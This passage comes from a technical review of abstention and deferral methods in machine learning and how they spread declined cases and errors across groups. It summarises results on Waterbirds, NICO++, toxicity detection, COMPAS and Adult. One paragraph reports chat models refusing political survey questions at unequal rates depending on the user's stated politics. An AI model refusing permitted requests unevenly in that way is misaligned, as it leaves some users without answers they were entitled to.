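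The formula does not give the deficit at any single threshold, and a group with lower coverage than others at one threshold can have higher coverage at another. In practice, though, how far a score pushed its lowest-ranked group down was a good guide to the coverage gap. Across the scores that Sahoo and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between the two at a target of 80% coverage was 0.88 on one dataset and 0.92 on the other. The correlations were only 0.61 and 0.65 for a measure of how well a score identifies groups, whether their scores are high or low, because a group with unusually high scores is easy to identify but seldom loses coverage. The scores share the same models and images, so these correlations rest on less independent evidence than the number of scores suggests.

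### Results at 80% coverage

The first dataset was Waterbirds, grouped as before by bird and background. The second, NICO++, has photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts: autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock and water. The team used separate unlabelled images to set one threshold for all groups, so that each model would answer about 80% of cases. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the margin first, then the figure for the maximum logit. The error rates cover answered images only.

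| Dataset and model | Coverage gap (points) | Worst-group error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, OpenAI CLIP | 13.3 → 4.2 | 28.1% → 26.1% | 9.8% → 12.2% |
| Waterbirds, LAION CLIP | 22.0 → 4.0 | 25.7% → 25.4% | 7.3% → 9.2% |
| Waterbirds, SigLIP | 15.6 → 6.2 | 5.3% → 7.1% | 1.5% → 3.0% |
| NICO++, OpenAI CLIP | 6.1 → 6.4 | 11.3% → 16.7% | 6.6% → 10.9% |
| NICO++, LAION CLIP | 7.3 → 4.7 | 8.8% → 15.4% | 5.2% → 9.3% |
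| NICO++, SigLIP | 9.6 → 5.3 | 2.6% → 9.1% | 1.9% → 5.8% |

On Waterbirds, the maximum logit cut the coverage gap by more than half for every model, and overall error rose by 1.5 to 2.3 points. The increase was small for the two CLIP models but doubled SigLIP's error rate. The changes in worst-group error were small enough to be due to chance.

On NICO++, error in the worst context rose by 5.4 to 6.6 points, and for OpenAI's model the coverage gap did not shrink, probably because the margin was not the main source of group differences there. On Waterbirds, the margin distinguished the groups far better than the average of the two logits did, while on NICO++ the average distinguished them about as well, or slightly better. Giving the average more influence on NICO++ therefore had less of a group difference to correct, and it still made the score less sensitive to how close the runner-up was.

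The groups in both datasets are backgrounds and settings, and Sahoo and colleagues warn against reading the results as evidence about fairness between people. An organisation that wanted to know which score gives more equal coverage across its groups of applicants would have to measure this on its own cases.

### The random-noise baseline

Declining cases at random closes the coverage gap between groups on average, but the remaining answers are no more accurate than at full coverage. For OpenAI's model on Waterbirds, random declining would leave an error rate of about 15.5%, compared with 9.8% for the margin score.

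Sahoo and colleagues built a series of scores that lie between the margin and a lottery:

mixed score = (1 − λ) × (percentile rank of the margin) + λ × (random number from 0 to 1)

They mixed the margin with random numbers at 11 values of λ from 0 to 1 and averaged each mixture's results over 20 random draws. A score is "noise-dominated" if one of these mixtures does at least as well on both coverage gap and overall error, and better on one of them. An operator using such a score would do better by adding random numbers to the margin instead. A fairness gain should beat this baseline because declining at random equalizes coverage by discarding information about which answers are likely to be wrong.

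On Waterbirds, the maximum logit beat the noise mixtures for all three models, with overall error 2.1 to 3.3 points lower at the same coverage gap. On NICO++, the noise mixtures beat the maximum logit for OpenAI's model. For the other two models, the maximum logit came within 0.4 points of the noise mixtures, so adding random numbers would have reduced the gap nearly as much.

Because the test uses overall error, a score can pass it and still harm the worst group. With a larger OpenAI model on Waterbirds, the maximum logit passed but raised worst-group error by 7.4 points.

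### Comments that mention identities

Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to detect toxic online comments and tested it on 20,000 comments. About 18,200 were background content, meaning they mentioned no identity group. When the model declined the 30% of comments on which it was least confident, its overall error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75%.

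The next table shows how many points higher the error rate was for comments that mentioned each identity than for background content.

| Coverage | White | Muslim | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.9 | 9.3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 90% | 13.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 80% | 13.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| 70% | 11.4 | 3.7 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

Surana concludes that deferral helps background content far more than content that mentions identities. In this table, that is clearly true only for comments mentioning white people. Abstention cut the overall error rate by about 86% but cut the error rate on those comments by only around half, while the other three gaps largely closed. The groups are small, with 276 test comments mentioning white people and 247 mentioning Muslims, so a few comments could explain the rise from 0.8 to 3.7 points.

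The model had high confidence in the errors that remained. For example, it gave the harmless comment "His skin is white like the Clintons." a 91% probability of being toxic. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 1.3 points across all comments, but by 8.7 points on those mentioning white people.

Surana also tried group DRO. Jones and colleagues had found that abstention helped every group after this kind of training, but in Surana's test the error rate rose as the model declined more comments. The gap for comments mentioning white people was still 20.5 points at full coverage, so group DRO seems to have failed to repair the classifier, and the result is not much of a reason to avoid repairing a classifier before adding a threshold.

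### Pupils on a mathematics platform

Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Defer*, found that abstention was spread much more evenly. They studied models that predict whether a pupil will answer the next question correctly on Eedi, an online mathematics platform. They measured confidence with Monte Carlo dropout, and the models declined the 20% of predictions that varied most between runs. This raised accuracy by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points from about 72%.

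Across three models, the abstention rate was 19–22% for female pupils, male pupils and those with no gender recorded. It rose with school year, from 15–18% in Years 5 to 8 to 22–29% in Years 9 to 11. Mitton and colleagues think this most likely reflects the harder mathematics that older pupils study, and do not regard it as unfair. Their own results leave some doubt about this explanation, since the models' total uncertainty was lower on harder questions, because they could confidently predict a wrong answer. However, abstention depended on a different measure, the variation between runs.

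The weakest quarter of pupils had the lowest abstention rate, at 16–17%. Mitton and colleagues see this as an advantage because the system does not send weak pupils to teachers by default. But if a teacher's review is better than an automated choice of the next question, the weakest pupils are the least likely to benefit. The proposed fallbacks include a teacher's review queue and an easier diagnostic question, but the team has not tested any in a classroom.

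### Refusals by chat models

Chat models can also decline a request because their training discourages certain answers, however confident they are. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues measured such refusals in *Framing the Narrative* (2026) by giving models a short biography of an imaginary user and then asking political survey questions. The groups are therefore defined by the user, not by the subject of the question. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5% of the time for conservative users, 16.2% for liberal users and 11.9% for politically neutral ones. By contrast, *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and LLaMA refused no career-advice prompts for any of eight identity groups. Refusing a survey question does the user little harm, but chat services often have no fallback for more serious requests either, which leaves the user without an answer.

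## Methods that control who is declined

Replacing a model's confidence score changes who it declines, but only as a side effect. Other methods build a target into the training or the rule for abstaining, but their targets conflict. Some ensure that abstention never lowers any group's accuracy, without constraining abstention rates. Others fix those rates, or decline predictions that look discriminatory or unstable. Most tests use old public datasets and include no working fallback for declined cases. The most common dataset is Adult, about 48,000 records from the 1994 US census, in which the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

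### Accuracy that rises in every group

*Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* gives a condition under which abstention cannot make a group's answers less accurate. Let Y be the correct answer, D the person's group, and Φ(X) the features that a network computes from the person's data. Sufficiency requires, for all groups a and b,

P(Y = 1 | Φ(X), D = a) = P(Y = 1 | Φ(X), D = b)

The group then adds no information about the answer once the features are known, and the features can yield a score that is calibrated within every group. With such a score, a group's selective accuracy is the average score of the members whose cases the model answers. A stricter threshold removes the lowest scores from that average, so accuracy cannot fall. The same holds for precision, the share of "yes" predictions that are correct.

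Real features rarely meet the condition exactly, so the training penalises departures from it:

loss = prediction loss + λ × I(Y; D | Φ(X))

The last term, conditional mutual information, measures how much the group still reveals about the answer, and is zero exactly when the condition holds. The algorithm estimates an upper bound on it by training a separate small predictor for each group on the shared features. It then compares the predictor for an example's own group with the predictor for a randomly drawn group. If the features are sufficient, swapping the predictors does not change the predictions.

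To create a bias in the Adult dataset, the researchers removed all but 50 of the high earners of one sex. The area between the two sexes' precision curves, roughly the average gap over all levels of coverage, was 0.220 with ordinary training, 0.116 with group DRO and 0.021 with the new penalty. The penalty also reduced the area under the overall accuracy curve from 0.931 to 0.887. On CelebA, CivilComments and CheXpert-device, it narrowed the gap and raised accuracy. The penalty does not limit abstention, so the model could still decline most cases from a group with many borderline ones.

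Shah, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, extended the idea to models that predict a quantity, such as a patient's annual medical costs. Their model f answers when its estimated uncertainty g(X) is at most τ, so a lower τ means lower coverage. They require, for every group d and any τ < τ′,

E[(Y − f(X))² | g(X) ≤ τ, D = d] ≤ E[(Y − f(X))² | g(X) ≤ τ′, D = d]

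One requirement is that no group's squared error may rise as the model declines more cases. An ordinary method did not meet this requirement on a public insurance dataset, where abstention reduced the error for women but increased it for men, the smaller group.

Their invented example shows how this can happen. Nine people in ten belong to a majority whose outcomes have a noise variance of 0.1x₁ + 0.15x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two features of the person, each between 0 and 1. In the minority, the variance is 0.1x₁ + 0.15(1 − x₂). A model without group membership as an input estimates the weighted average of the two, 0.015 + 0.1x₁ + 0.12x₂. For a minority member with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.1, the model estimates a variance of 0.027, but the true value is 0.135. For another with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.9, it estimates 0.123, but the true value is 0.015. A strict threshold therefore declines the second person,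 even though that person's outcome is easier to predict, and accepts the first. When x₂ was left out of the uncertainty estimate, abstention reduced error in both groups, but overall error was slightly higher than with x₂ included.

Shah and colleagues offer two training algorithms, one of which penalises mutual information, as before. The other requires only that people with the same features have the same mean and variance of Y in every group, which is enough because squared error depends on nothing else. Both need correct answers and group labels for the training data, but not group labels for new cases.

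### Setting each group's abstention rate

An operator with a fixed number of caseworkers may want to choose the abstention rates directly. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, minimise the error rate on answered cases under two constraints for every group s:

P(answer | S = s) = αₛ

P(yes | answer, S = s) = P(yes | answer)

The first constraint sets each group's coverage, and the second requires demographic parity, meaning equal approval rates, among the people who get an answer. The best rule under these constraints gives each group its own band of scores in which the model abstains.

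The algorithm finds the bands by taking the scores of any trained model and solving a linear programme on a fresh sample of cases. The sample needs group labels but no correct answers, because neither constraint depends on them, so the constraints hold approximately even if the original model is poor. With two groups, the bound on the error in coverage is 2.4 points for a group with 10,000 sampled cases and 7.8 points for one with 1,000, each with 95% probability. A minority group therefore needs as many sampled cases as the majority for the same bound.

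On a dataset of 1,000 German bank customers, declining 1% of cases preserved the original model's accuracy and brought men's and women's approval rates much closer together. The test set had only 200 people, so 1% was two people, and the results varied a lot between repetitions. The far larger Adult dataset showed the same pattern with less variation.

Parity among answered cases has a loophole. Suppose a model approves 30 people out of 100 and then declines ten whom it would have refused. The approval rate among answered cases rises from 30% to 33%, although nobody else has been approved. Yin, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Classifiers That Abstain Without Harm*, use a similar example to argue for counting approvals as a share of the whole group, declined members included. Their constraints apply to every group z:

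- approval rates in any two groups differ by at most ε
- P(abstain | z) ≤ δ_z
- error rate on answered cases ≤ (1 + η_z) × e_z

Here e_z is the group's error rate under the original model at full coverage. If η_z is zero, no group's answers may be less accurate than they were under that model. The method can also equalise approval rates among qualified people only.

An integer programme, which optimises over yes-or-no choices, determines for each training example whether to abstain and whether to reverse the model's prediction. It needs the correct answers, so it cannot run on new cases. Two neural networks therefore learn to predict its choices from a person's features and the model's original score.

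The guarantee covers the integer programme, not the networks that imitate it. With abstention capped at 10% and parity as the goal, the networks matched about 94% of the programme's choices on the Adult training data. On COMPAS, a set of US court records for predicting reoffending, they matched 90% of the abstentions and 80% of the reversals. Accuracy fell slightly for some groups in the tests, but the method generally reduced disparities more and lost less accuracy than the sufficiency penalty or a version of Madras and colleagues' method.

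Yin and colleagues also prove which group has to bear the abstentions. Let q be the share of a group that is qualified, and let H be the group with the higher share and L the other. Parity is achievable only if

δ_H ≥ 1 − [1 + ε + (1 + η_L) e_L − q_H + q_L] / [1 − (1 + η_H) e_H]

If the qualified shares differ by 30 points, both error rates are 10% and may not rise, and ε is 5 points, the cap on H's abstention rate must be at least 1 − 0.85/0.90, or 5.6%. Group L has no such minimum. Abstaining on qualified members of H lowers its approval rate without counting as an error, which closes the measured approval gap. The gap reopens if the fallback then approves all of those people. If the fallback denies them all, the system has reached parity by turning away qualified applicants.

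### Why equal coverage can hurt both groups

Yin and colleagues show that requiring similar abstention rates across groups raises overall error. A small invented example makes the reason visible.

In a hypothetical example, easy cases have a 5% risk of error and hard ones 40%. Hard cases make up 10% of group A and 40% of group B. Abstaining harms the person 0.2 times as much as an error, perhaps because an expert takes over after a short delay. By Chow's rule, the model should decline the hard cases, whose risk of error exceeds 20%, and answer the easy ones. Coverage is then 90% in A and 60% in B. If the groups are equally large, overall coverage is 75%, so an operator could require 75% coverage in both without changing the total number of cases that go to the expert.

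To reach 75% in A, the model has to decline 15 easy cases per 100 people in addition to the 10 hard ones. In B, it has to answer 15 of the 40 hard cases.

| Policy | Selective error, A | Selective error, B | Cost per 100, A | Cost per 100, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 8.5% | 19% | 8.5 | 19 |
| Decline only hard cases | 5% | 5% | 6.5 | 11 |
| 75% coverage in both | 5% | 12% | 8.75 | 14 |

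Equal coverage leaves both groups worse off than declining only the hard cases. Group A would do slightly better with no abstention than with equal coverage. The policy shifts expert attention to people in A who mostly don't need it, leaving less for people in B who do.

Now suppose that abstaining harms someone in B half as much as an error, because they lose a job offer while waiting several months. Declining B's hard cases then does as much harm as 23 errors per 100 people, compared with 19 for answering everyone. Equal coverage limits the damage from a bad fallback, reducing the total to 21.5, but a system that took the harm of abstaining into account would not decline anyone in B.

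Equal coverage can also help when the scores are wrong. If the cases in B that were scored as hard have a true error risk of 5%, and each abstention again adds a loss of 0.2, then 75% coverage reduces B's total loss from 11 to 8.75. Correcting the scores and answering every case would reduce it to 5.

The right constraint therefore depends on what happens to declined cases. A cap on a group's abstention rate protects its members when those cases end in denial or a long delay, but it deprives them of help when a good expert would review the cases. Schreuder and Chzhen suggest that an operator might deliberately send more cases from a disadvantaged group to human review, but they warn that their method assumes the reviewers are accurate and fair.

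The cost of abstaining can also differ within a group. If abstention leads to automatic denial, it harms an eligible applicant but gives an ineligible one the correct result. *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* (Casacuberta and Kanade, 2025) allows the cost of abstaining to depend on the correct answer. Suppose a wrong decision costs 1, and abstaining costs 0.3 for an eligible person and 0.1 for an ineligible one. If the probability of eligibility is p, abstaining has an expected cost of 0.1 + 0.2p, so the model should refuse when p is below 12.5%, approve when it is above 75%, and abstain in between. With a flat cost of 0.2, the limits would be 20% and 80%. The unequal costs therefore lead the model to approve some people it would otherwise abstain on, and to abstain on some it would otherwise refuse.

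The method trains one predictor and applies the costs afterwards, so an operator whose backlog doubles can change the limits without retraining. On 10,000 synthetic cases with these unequal costs, it answered 42.9% of cases at an average loss of 0.144. A decision tree trained for the same costs answered 2.5% at an average loss of 0.198.

### Groups that overlap

A person can belong to several groups at once, and equal treatment of women and of migrants does not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women. For overlapping groups, Casacuberta and Kanade compare the model's abstention with what is achievable in each group. The model's total error must be at most ε, and for every group g,

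P(in g and declined) ≤ min over c of P(in g and c abstains) + ε

Here c ranges over simple selective classifiers, and the best one can differ by group. Group B in the example above could therefore keep its higher abstention rate if no simple classifier could do better.

The algorithm requires a predictor that is calibrated overall and "multiaccurate", meaning that its average prediction matches the average outcome in each group and in the parts of each group that a simple rule picks out. The model then answers only when the predicted probability is within ε of 0 or 1. The proof requires the predictor to meet these conditions to within ε²/8, which is about 0.03 percentage points when ε is 5%. Achieving that precision would take a great deal of labelled data.

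The guarantee is also weaker for small groups, because ε is a share of the whole population. If ε is 1% and a group makes up 2% of people, the model can decline an extra half of the group and still comply. The guarantee is also weak when outcomes are partly random throughout a group. Each c combines a rule with no false positives and a rule with no false negatives, and gives a prediction only where the two agree. With partly random outcomes, such rules agree on almost nobody, so a model that declined the entire group could pass.

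### Declining unfair or unstable predictions

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that sends a case to a person when its confidence is low or when its prediction looks discriminatory.

Their method starts by searching for rules such as "black, with a master's degree: low income". If the model predicts low income for 90% of the people who fit the rule, but for only 40% of people of other races with the same degree, the difference of 50 points marks the group as at risk. The method then checks the individual by situation testing. It finds the ten most similar people in a reference group, such as white men, and the ten most similar outside it, and compares how many in each set had the good outcome. A difference of more than 30 points counts as unfair. With v as the model's confidence, the decision is

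- fair and v ≥ τ_f: answer
- fair and v < τ_f: abstain
- unfair and v ≥ τ_u: abstain
- unfair and v < τ_u: reverse the prediction

Lenders and colleagues tested this on US census data, again predicting high or low income, at a target coverage of 80%. When the model abstained based on uncertainty alone, the rate at which it wrongly predicted low income for high earners was 40 percentage points higher for black women than for white men. Abstaining this way had lowered the rate for white men and raised it for the other groups. The new method reduced the gap to 20 points. Its accuracy was 80%, compared with 83% for uncertainty alone and 78% at full coverage.

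The reviewer also sees the reason for each referral. Two black women in management were referred under the same rule. Many of the white men compared with the first woman had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might let the model's prediction for her stand. The second woman had similar education and hours to her comparison group, which gives a reviewer grounds to overrule the model. Lenders and colleagues have not tested whether reviewers would respond this way.

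Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, abstain when the answer depends on the accident of which examples were in the training set. They train B models on random resamples of the data. If B₀ of them answer no and B₁ answer yes, self-consistency is the chance that two randomly chosen models agree:

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)]

The system gives the models' majority answer if the share of model pairs that agree is at least κ, and otherwise abstains. With 100 models and κ = 0.75, a 90–10 split puts that share at 0.82, so the system answers, while an 85–15 split puts it at 0.74, so the system abstains. The method needs no group labels, but training many models takes computing time.

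Self-consistency guarantees stability but not fairness or accuracy, since models trained on the same biased records can all make the same mistake. In *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark that included self-consistency, abstention lowered overall error but did not balance predictions between groups. Methods that never abstained scored best on five of its six fairness measures. Stability still matters to a person whose application would have succeeded if the model had been trained on a different random sample, but an operator cannot count on it to narrow gaps between groups.

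### Uncertainty that better data could remove

Before choosing a constraint, an operator should find out whether the model is uncertain about a group because there are too few records, a relevant fact is missing, or the outcomes would remain unpredictable even with better data.

O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, separate a shortage of records from the other two causes. They put everyone with identical recorded values into one profile. If T of the N people in a profile had the outcome, the evidence about its true rate is a Beta(T + 1, N − T + 1) distribution, which gives a range of plausible counts, from V_min to V_max, for another N people of the same kind. Identical people must get the same answer, so the model can only predict 0 or N. It abstains when the evidence rules out both:

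V_min > 0 and V_max < N

If three of the six people in a profile had the outcome, there is about a 5% chance that none of another six would. The test cannot exclude that possibility at the method's strict significance levels, so the model answers. It uses an optimiser to keep its predictions consistent with the evidence on broader groups. If 51 of 100 people had the outcome, the test excludes both answers and the model abstains. More records of the same kind would only confirm that the rate is near 50%.

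The method declines 50.4% of the people in Adult, 9.6% in COMPAS and 11.3% in a bank marketing dataset. One declined COMPAS profile contains 126 men, 45% of whom reoffended, and three ordinary models predicted that none of them would. On the COMPAS cases it answers, the method is right 77.6% of the time, against 67–69% for those models. But the method had access to every case in the evaluation, while the models trained on 80% of them, so the comparison provides little evidence about accuracy on new defendants.

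The test is also stricter than its rationale suggests. In a profile of 1,000 people with 900 positives, predicting "yes" for everyone would be correct 90% of the time. The method would still abstain at the significance level it uses for Adult, because 1,000 positives out of 1,000 is implausible. The 50.4% therefore probably includes many people whose outcome the model could predict fairly well.

Small profiles have the opposite problem, because at the same significance level the method can never decline a profile of 25 people or fewer. In Adult, 37% of non-white people are in profiles this small, compared with 9% of white people. This keeps the method from declining minorities for being rare, as a confidence threshold might, but it also means that they get answers based on little evidence.

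Even when a 50% rate is well established, the uncertainty about each case is irreducible only given the information on file. O'Neill and Costello suggest collecting more variables to distinguish between cases with the same profile, or sending the case to a person. In Shah and colleagues' example, correcting the uncertainty estimate is the better remedy, because half of the minority's cases were more predictable than the model estimated.

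Agreement between retrained models doesn't show that they have enough evidence to predict a group's outcomes. If everyone with a certain profile has a 60% chance of repaying a loan, every model trained on enough data will predict repayment and be wrong for about 40% of them. A more direct check is to retrain with more records from the group and see whether its abstention rate falls. If it doesn't, the operator can collect a missing fact about a few hundred people and try again. Imposing equal coverage instead would force the model to answer cases for which it still lacks evidence.

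### When the method needs to know a person's group

| Proposal | What it controls | Group labels in training | Group label for a new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* | Accuracy and precision in each group as coverage falls | Yes | No |
| Shah and colleagues | Squared error in each group as coverage falls | Yes | No |
| Schreuder and Chzhen | Group coverage and approval rates | Yes | Yes |
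| Yin and colleagues | Abstention, error and approval gaps | Yes | No |
| Lenders and colleagues | Differences between similar people | Yes | Yes |
| Cooper and colleagues | Agreement between retrained models | No | No |
| Casacuberta and Kanade | Abstention in overlapping groups | Yes | Yes, or data that reveal it |
| O'Neill and Costello | Consistency with the evidence on each profile | Yes, as ordinary variables | Yes, if the profiles include it |

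Like group DRO, methods that use group labels only in training need examples labelled by group. They don't use the label when making decisions, so two people with identical data get the same score and the same decision about abstaining, even if that score is reliable for one group and misleading for the other. A method that also uses the label for decisions can correct this by giving each group its own threshold, but this openly treats groups differently and may be unlawful in some settings.

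## Learning to defer when the human decision-maker is biased

Unlike the methods above, learning to defer uses a training objective that includes the human decision-maker's mistakes, so the model can keep cases that a biased person would probably get wrong. When Madras and colleagues tested this with simulated decision-makers, their model deferred fewer cases from the groups that the decision-maker judged badly, so unequal deferral counteracted the bias. The method needs detailed data about the decision-maker's mistakes, which organisations rarely have.

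### The deferral loss

Let s be 1 if the model passes a case on and 0 if it answers. The losses for one case are

rejection loss = (1 − s) × model's loss + s × c

deferral loss = (1 − s) × model's loss + s × (decision-maker's loss + d)

Here c is the fixed penalty from Chow's rule, and d is an optional penalty for using the decision-maker's time. If the decision-maker has the same loss a on every case (a = 0 for a perfect decision-maker), the two formulas are identical when c = a + d. If the loss varies from case to case, no single value of c can replace it.

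In an invented example, a model is right on 95% of easy cases and 65% of hard ones, and 40% of the cases in both group A and group B are hard. The decision-maker is right on 80% of A's cases and 55% of B's, whether easy or hard. The groups are equally large, so the decision-maker's average error rate is 32.5%. If c equals that average, a rejecting model rejects every hard case, because its error rate on them is 35%. A deferring model with d = 0 defers only on A's hard cases.

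| Policy | System accuracy, A | System accuracy, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers everyone | 83% | 83% | None |
| Rejection: every hard case goes to the decision-maker | 89% | 79% | 10 points |
| Deferral: only A's hard cases go | 89% | 83% | 6 points |

Rejection covers 60% of each group but has the widest gap in outcomes. Deferral covers 60% of group A and 100% of group B, so an audit of coverage alone would flag deferral, even though it is the better of the two policies. Deferral protects group B from the decision-maker's mistakes, but only group A gets any help from a person. Group B would need a different decision-maker to benefit in the same way.

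### Penalising unequal errors

The deferral loss adds up mistakes without regard to who suffers them. Madras and colleagues therefore add a penalty for departures from equalised odds, a standard that requires two groups to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate:

penalty = ½ × (gap in false positive rates + gap in false negative rates)

Suppose a system wrongly predicts reoffending for 30% of the black defendants who do not reoffend and 20% of the other defendants who do not. Among defendants who do reoffend, it fails to predict this for 25% of black defendants and 35% of the others. Both gaps are 10 percentage points, so the penalty is 0.10. The developer multiplies the penalty by a chosen weight and adds the result to the deferral loss.

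The penalty applies to the system's final decisions, including those made by the human decision-maker. The model can therefore reduce the penalty by changing its own answers or by changing whose cases it passes to the decision-maker.

### Thresholding a finished model or training the rule with it

The simpler way to build a deferring system is to take a trained model and send the human decision-maker the cases whose scores fall between two thresholds. Madras and colleagues gave each group its own pair of thresholds, tried 1,000 random combinations and kept the one with the lowest loss.

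This method can account for the decision-maker's average performance in each group, but otherwise it uses only the score. It treats two people in the same group with the same score the same way, even if the decision-maker is reliable for one and careless with the other.

The alternative is to train the model to output both a prediction and the probability of passing the case to the human decision-maker. That probability depends on the person's data as well as the model's score. During training, the system passes cases on at random with that probability, so both outputs adapt to the decision-maker's record. In use, it passes on a case when the probability exceeds 50%. This version can learn, for example, that the decision-maker is unreliable for young defendants.

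### Three simulated decision-makers

The experiments used COMPAS and Heritage Health, a dataset of patients' insurance claims, prescriptions and laboratory tests. On Heritage Health, the model predicts the Charlson Index, which summarises a patient's other illnesses and is related to their chance of dying within the next several years.

| | COMPAS | Heritage Health |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Reoffending while on bail | Charlson Index above zero |
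| Groups in the fairness penalty | Black and non-black | Over and under 70 |
| Decision-maker's extra information | Whether the defendant violently reoffended | The patient's main condition |
| Error rate, model alone | 29% | 21% |
| Error rate, accurate decision-maker | 24% | 16% |
| Subgroup with flipped predictions | Defendants below the mean age | Men |

Each decision-maker was another neural network with the extra information in the table. The researchers trained the accurate one without a fairness penalty and the highly biased one with a negative weight on that penalty, which rewarded unequal error rates. They made the inconsistent one by flipping predictions for one subgroup with 30% probability.

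With the accurate decision-maker, learning to defer achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and equalised odds than rejection did. Most of the benefit was in fairness, because the decision-maker was already accurate. The benefit was largest for models that deferred many cases.

The deferring models kept their advantage over the rejecting models when the decision-maker was highly biased. Across more than 1,000 settings on COMPAS, they deferred fewer cases to this decision-maker than to the accurate one, and they deferred at different rates for black and non-black defendants. The rejecting models behaved much the same with both decision-makers, as expected, because their loss has no term for the decision-maker's errors.

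The result is clearest for the inconsistent decision-maker. If its error rate on COMPAS was 24% for all ages before the flips, the flips raised it to about 40% for younger defendants, well above the model's 29%. On both datasets, the deferring models deferred more cases from the subgroup where the decision-maker was reliable and fewer from the one where it was unreliable. They were more accurate than the rejecting models at every deferral rate. The best of them was also more accurate than either the decision-maker or the model alone, even though the decision-maker was less accurate overall than the model.

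Madras and colleagues also measured each model's lowest accuracy across four subgroups, such as young black defendants. The deferring models with the highest overall accuracy also had the highest accuracy in their worst subgroup.

### How much the simulations prove

The extra information given to the simulated decision-maker on COMPAS is unrealistic. It shows whether a defendant went on to commit a violent crime, which reveals the right answer for every defendant who did. No judge has that information at a bail hearing. The patient's main condition, used in the health data, is a more realistic example of what a doctor might know.

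The bias is also unusually easy to learn, because the flips depend on age or sex, which are among the model's inputs, and occur with a fixed probability. A real official might be careless with people who share a trait missing from the records, and the model could then detect the problem only through features correlated with that trait. Applying the separate thresholds also requires knowing the person's group in each new case. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) is among the newer papers on learning to defer that have shifted from algorithmic to human bias. The next section covers experiments with real reviewers.

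Madras and colleagues' original method looks less effective when tested with recorded human predictions. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) compared seven deferral methods on 1,000 COMPAS cases that people had also assessed. The original method had a system accuracy of 66.3%, against 67.8% for a threshold on the model's confidence. Each test set had only about 200 people, so the difference amounts to three cases. The gap was wider in a harder test on heavily distorted photographs, at 60.4% against 75.6%. Mozannar and colleagues note that the loss is difficult to optimise, which would explain why a sound objective can still produce a poor system. They did not compare the methods' error rates between groups.

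### Choosing among several experts

If one decision-maker judges a group badly, another may judge it better. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, train a classifier together with a "deferrer", which gives each expert a weight for each case. The classifier counts as one of the experts, and the final answer is a weighted vote. The deferrer learns to give more weight to experts who are right about similar cases.

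Training for overall accuracy can still favour experts who are good with the largest group. Keswani and colleagues offer two corrections. The balanced version weights each group's average loss equally, and the minimax version minimises the largest group loss, as group DRO does. Both need group labels for training but not for new cases. With two groups, they prove that the best minimax solution never has a wider gap in loss between the groups than the best ordinary solution.

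The system was tested on judging whether Twitter posts were offensive. The posts were grouped by whether a language model had classified their dialect as African-American English (AAE). One test used 20 simulated experts, 15 of whom were less accurate on AAE posts, and another used 170 real crowdworkers. The table shows accuracy.

| Method | Simulated experts: AAE | Simulated experts: other | Crowdworkers: AAE | Crowdworkers: other |
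|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 96% | 86% | 80% | 76% |
| Ordinary training | 97% | 89% | 83% | 87% |
| Balanced | 98% | 92% | 81% | 87% |
| Minimax | 97% | 98% | 83% | 87% |

In the simulation, a randomly chosen committee was right on only 85% of AAE posts, 11 points below the classifier alone. Adding people therefore harmed this group unless the system chose them carefully. Minimax training avoided this harm and nearly eliminated errors on the other posts. However, the classifier had only about 5% of the voting weight, so the system relied mainly on well-organised human experts.

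With the crowdworkers, neither correction improved on ordinary training. The system raised accuracy by only 3 points on AAE posts, compared with 11 points on other posts. Individual crowdworkers' accuracies ranged from 38% to 98%. Of the 170, 92 did better on non-AAE posts and 75 on AAE posts, so the average bias was small. Each worker had labelled only 50 to 100 posts, so the deferrer had little evidence about which workers were good at labelling which posts. When the deferrer had to pick a limited committee, it needed around 60 members to match the classifier. A majority vote of the roughly ten people who had labelled each post was right 87% of the time, compared with 85% for the trained system.

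### Where the labels come from

Every method so far assumes that the developer can tell when the decision-maker was wrong. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) point out that training requires a human decision on every training case and a correct answer that does not come from the same people. With several experts, it ideally requires a decision from each expert on every case.

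Ordinary records seldom meet these conditions. In online fraud detection, analysts might review only the 5% of purchases that are hardest for the software to classify, so their reviews are a poor guide to how they would judge the rest. The decision may also determine whether the correct answer is observed. A court can learn whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if a judge grants bail, and a lender can learn whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan.

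Once a system stops deferring a group's cases to human reviewers because they used to judge those cases badly, it collects almost no evidence about whether the reviewers have improved. An operator could send reviewers a small random sample of the group's cases, but some people in the sample would then get worse decisions.

The method fails if the decision-maker's own decisions serve as the correct answers. Even a biased decision-maker then appears to have zero loss on every case. By the result above, learning to defer becomes ordinary rejection, and training does nothing to protect the group that the decision-maker treats badly. The usual accuracy figures would not reveal this, because they would use the same labels.

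In *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022) studied this problem in systems with several experts. For example, a company with no suitable data might have its employees label job applications, then train a classifier on those labels and send uncertain cases back to the same employees.

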